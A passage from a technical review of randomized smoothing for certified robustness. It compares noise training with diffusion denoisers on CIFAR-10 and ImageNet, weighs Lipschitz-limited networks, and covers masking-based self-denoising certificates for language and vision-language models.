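| ImageNet, 1 | 60.1 | 64 | 45.0 |
| ImageNet, 2 | 39.4 | 40 | 30.4 |

The first column is the most reliable for ImageNet because it uses 1,000 test images instead of 100. Noise training remains competitive at large radii on CIFAR-10. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* takes its strongest model for that range from Sun and colleagues, who modified plain noise training without adding a denoiser.

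Differences of a few points between papers can come from the number of noisy copies used per image. At $\sigma = 0.25$ and radius 0.75, Carlini and colleagues certified 45% of CIFAR-10 images with 100,000 copies, while *Dual Randomized Smoothing* certified 35% with the same method and 10,000 copies. With 10,000 copies, an image can be certified at that radius only if at most three of them disagree with the majority vote.

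Noise training has also improved on ImageNet, where a large network trained directly on noise can do better than an unmodified classifier behind a denoiser. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train one network to classify noisy images without a separate denoiser. Pre-training teaches it to represent an image similarly when the same noise vector is scaled to neighbouring noise levels, and differently from other images. They then fine-tune it on labelled noisy images. They report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than Carlini and colleagues' denoiser method, and up to 11.6% higher at large radii, with 85 times less computation per prediction.

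On CIFAR-10, extra data accounts for little of the progress. A residual network placed after a diffusion denoiser used no outside images, and after fine-tuning it certified 63.8% at radius 0.5, compared with 43% for plain noise training. Using a larger pre-trained transformer instead added only 1.7 points at that radius and lost about a point at radius 1. The diffusion model may generalise better than a noise-trained classifier because it has to predict thousands of pixel values for each image instead of one label. But it has 50 million parameters, and no experiment here compares it with a noise-trained classifier of the same size and training budget.

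On ImageNet, the effects of model size and training data are harder to separate from the effect of the method. The denoiser and classifier that Carlini and colleagues used have 857 million parameters in total, about 33 times as many as the 50-layer network in the standard noise-training results, and the classifier was pre-trained on extra data. Size alone does not explain the results, since Jang and colleagues did better with a classifier less than a third as large, while updating only 1% of its weights. Lei and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising with model size and batch size.

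Evidence on the effect of more training data is stronger for networks certified through built-in Lipschitz limits than for smoothed classifiers. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports gains of up to 8 points from generated images and a separate estimate of about 5% more certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each doubling of the training set. Smoothed classifiers may not improve at the same rate. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales Lipschitz-limited networks to billions of parameters and avoids the extra computation for sampling and the small failure probability that come with smoothing.

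Lin and colleagues claim stronger certificates than standard smoothing without any noise training. Their method approximates the network's features linearly around the clean image, derives an approximate distribution of the class probabilities, and samples from that distribution. The confidence bound covers the sampling error but not the approximation error, which can be large at the usual noise levels. A network trained only on clean images could therefore receive a large certified radius even if most of its actual votes under noise were wrong, so these results are not comparable with those in the table.

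### Large vision and language models

For large pre-trained vision models, a denoiser often replaces noise training. *Beyond Classification* (2025) puts a diffusion model in front of unmodified vision models and tests tasks other than classification. The computation needed for sampling is a bigger obstacle for models that generate text from images, so *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* studies how the certified radius and accuracy depend on the number of noisy copies, to help users use fewer.

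Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so text needs a different kind of noise. A common choice is to mask random words, which gives a certificate against replacing a limited number of words rather than one based on Euclidean distance. Earlier methods fine-tuned the language model on masked text or trained a separate denoiser. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) has the model repair the masked text itself before classifying it, with no further training and no access to its weights. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) does this by prompting the model for a fluent sentence with the same meaning. A language model can do this because filling in missing words is close to what it learned in pre-training.

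Noise training is still used for more specialised systems. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trains its classifier on noisy inputs and certifies it with 200 noisy copies of each input. The inputs describe network traffic, which may have no ready-made denoiser comparable to the diffusion models available for photographs.
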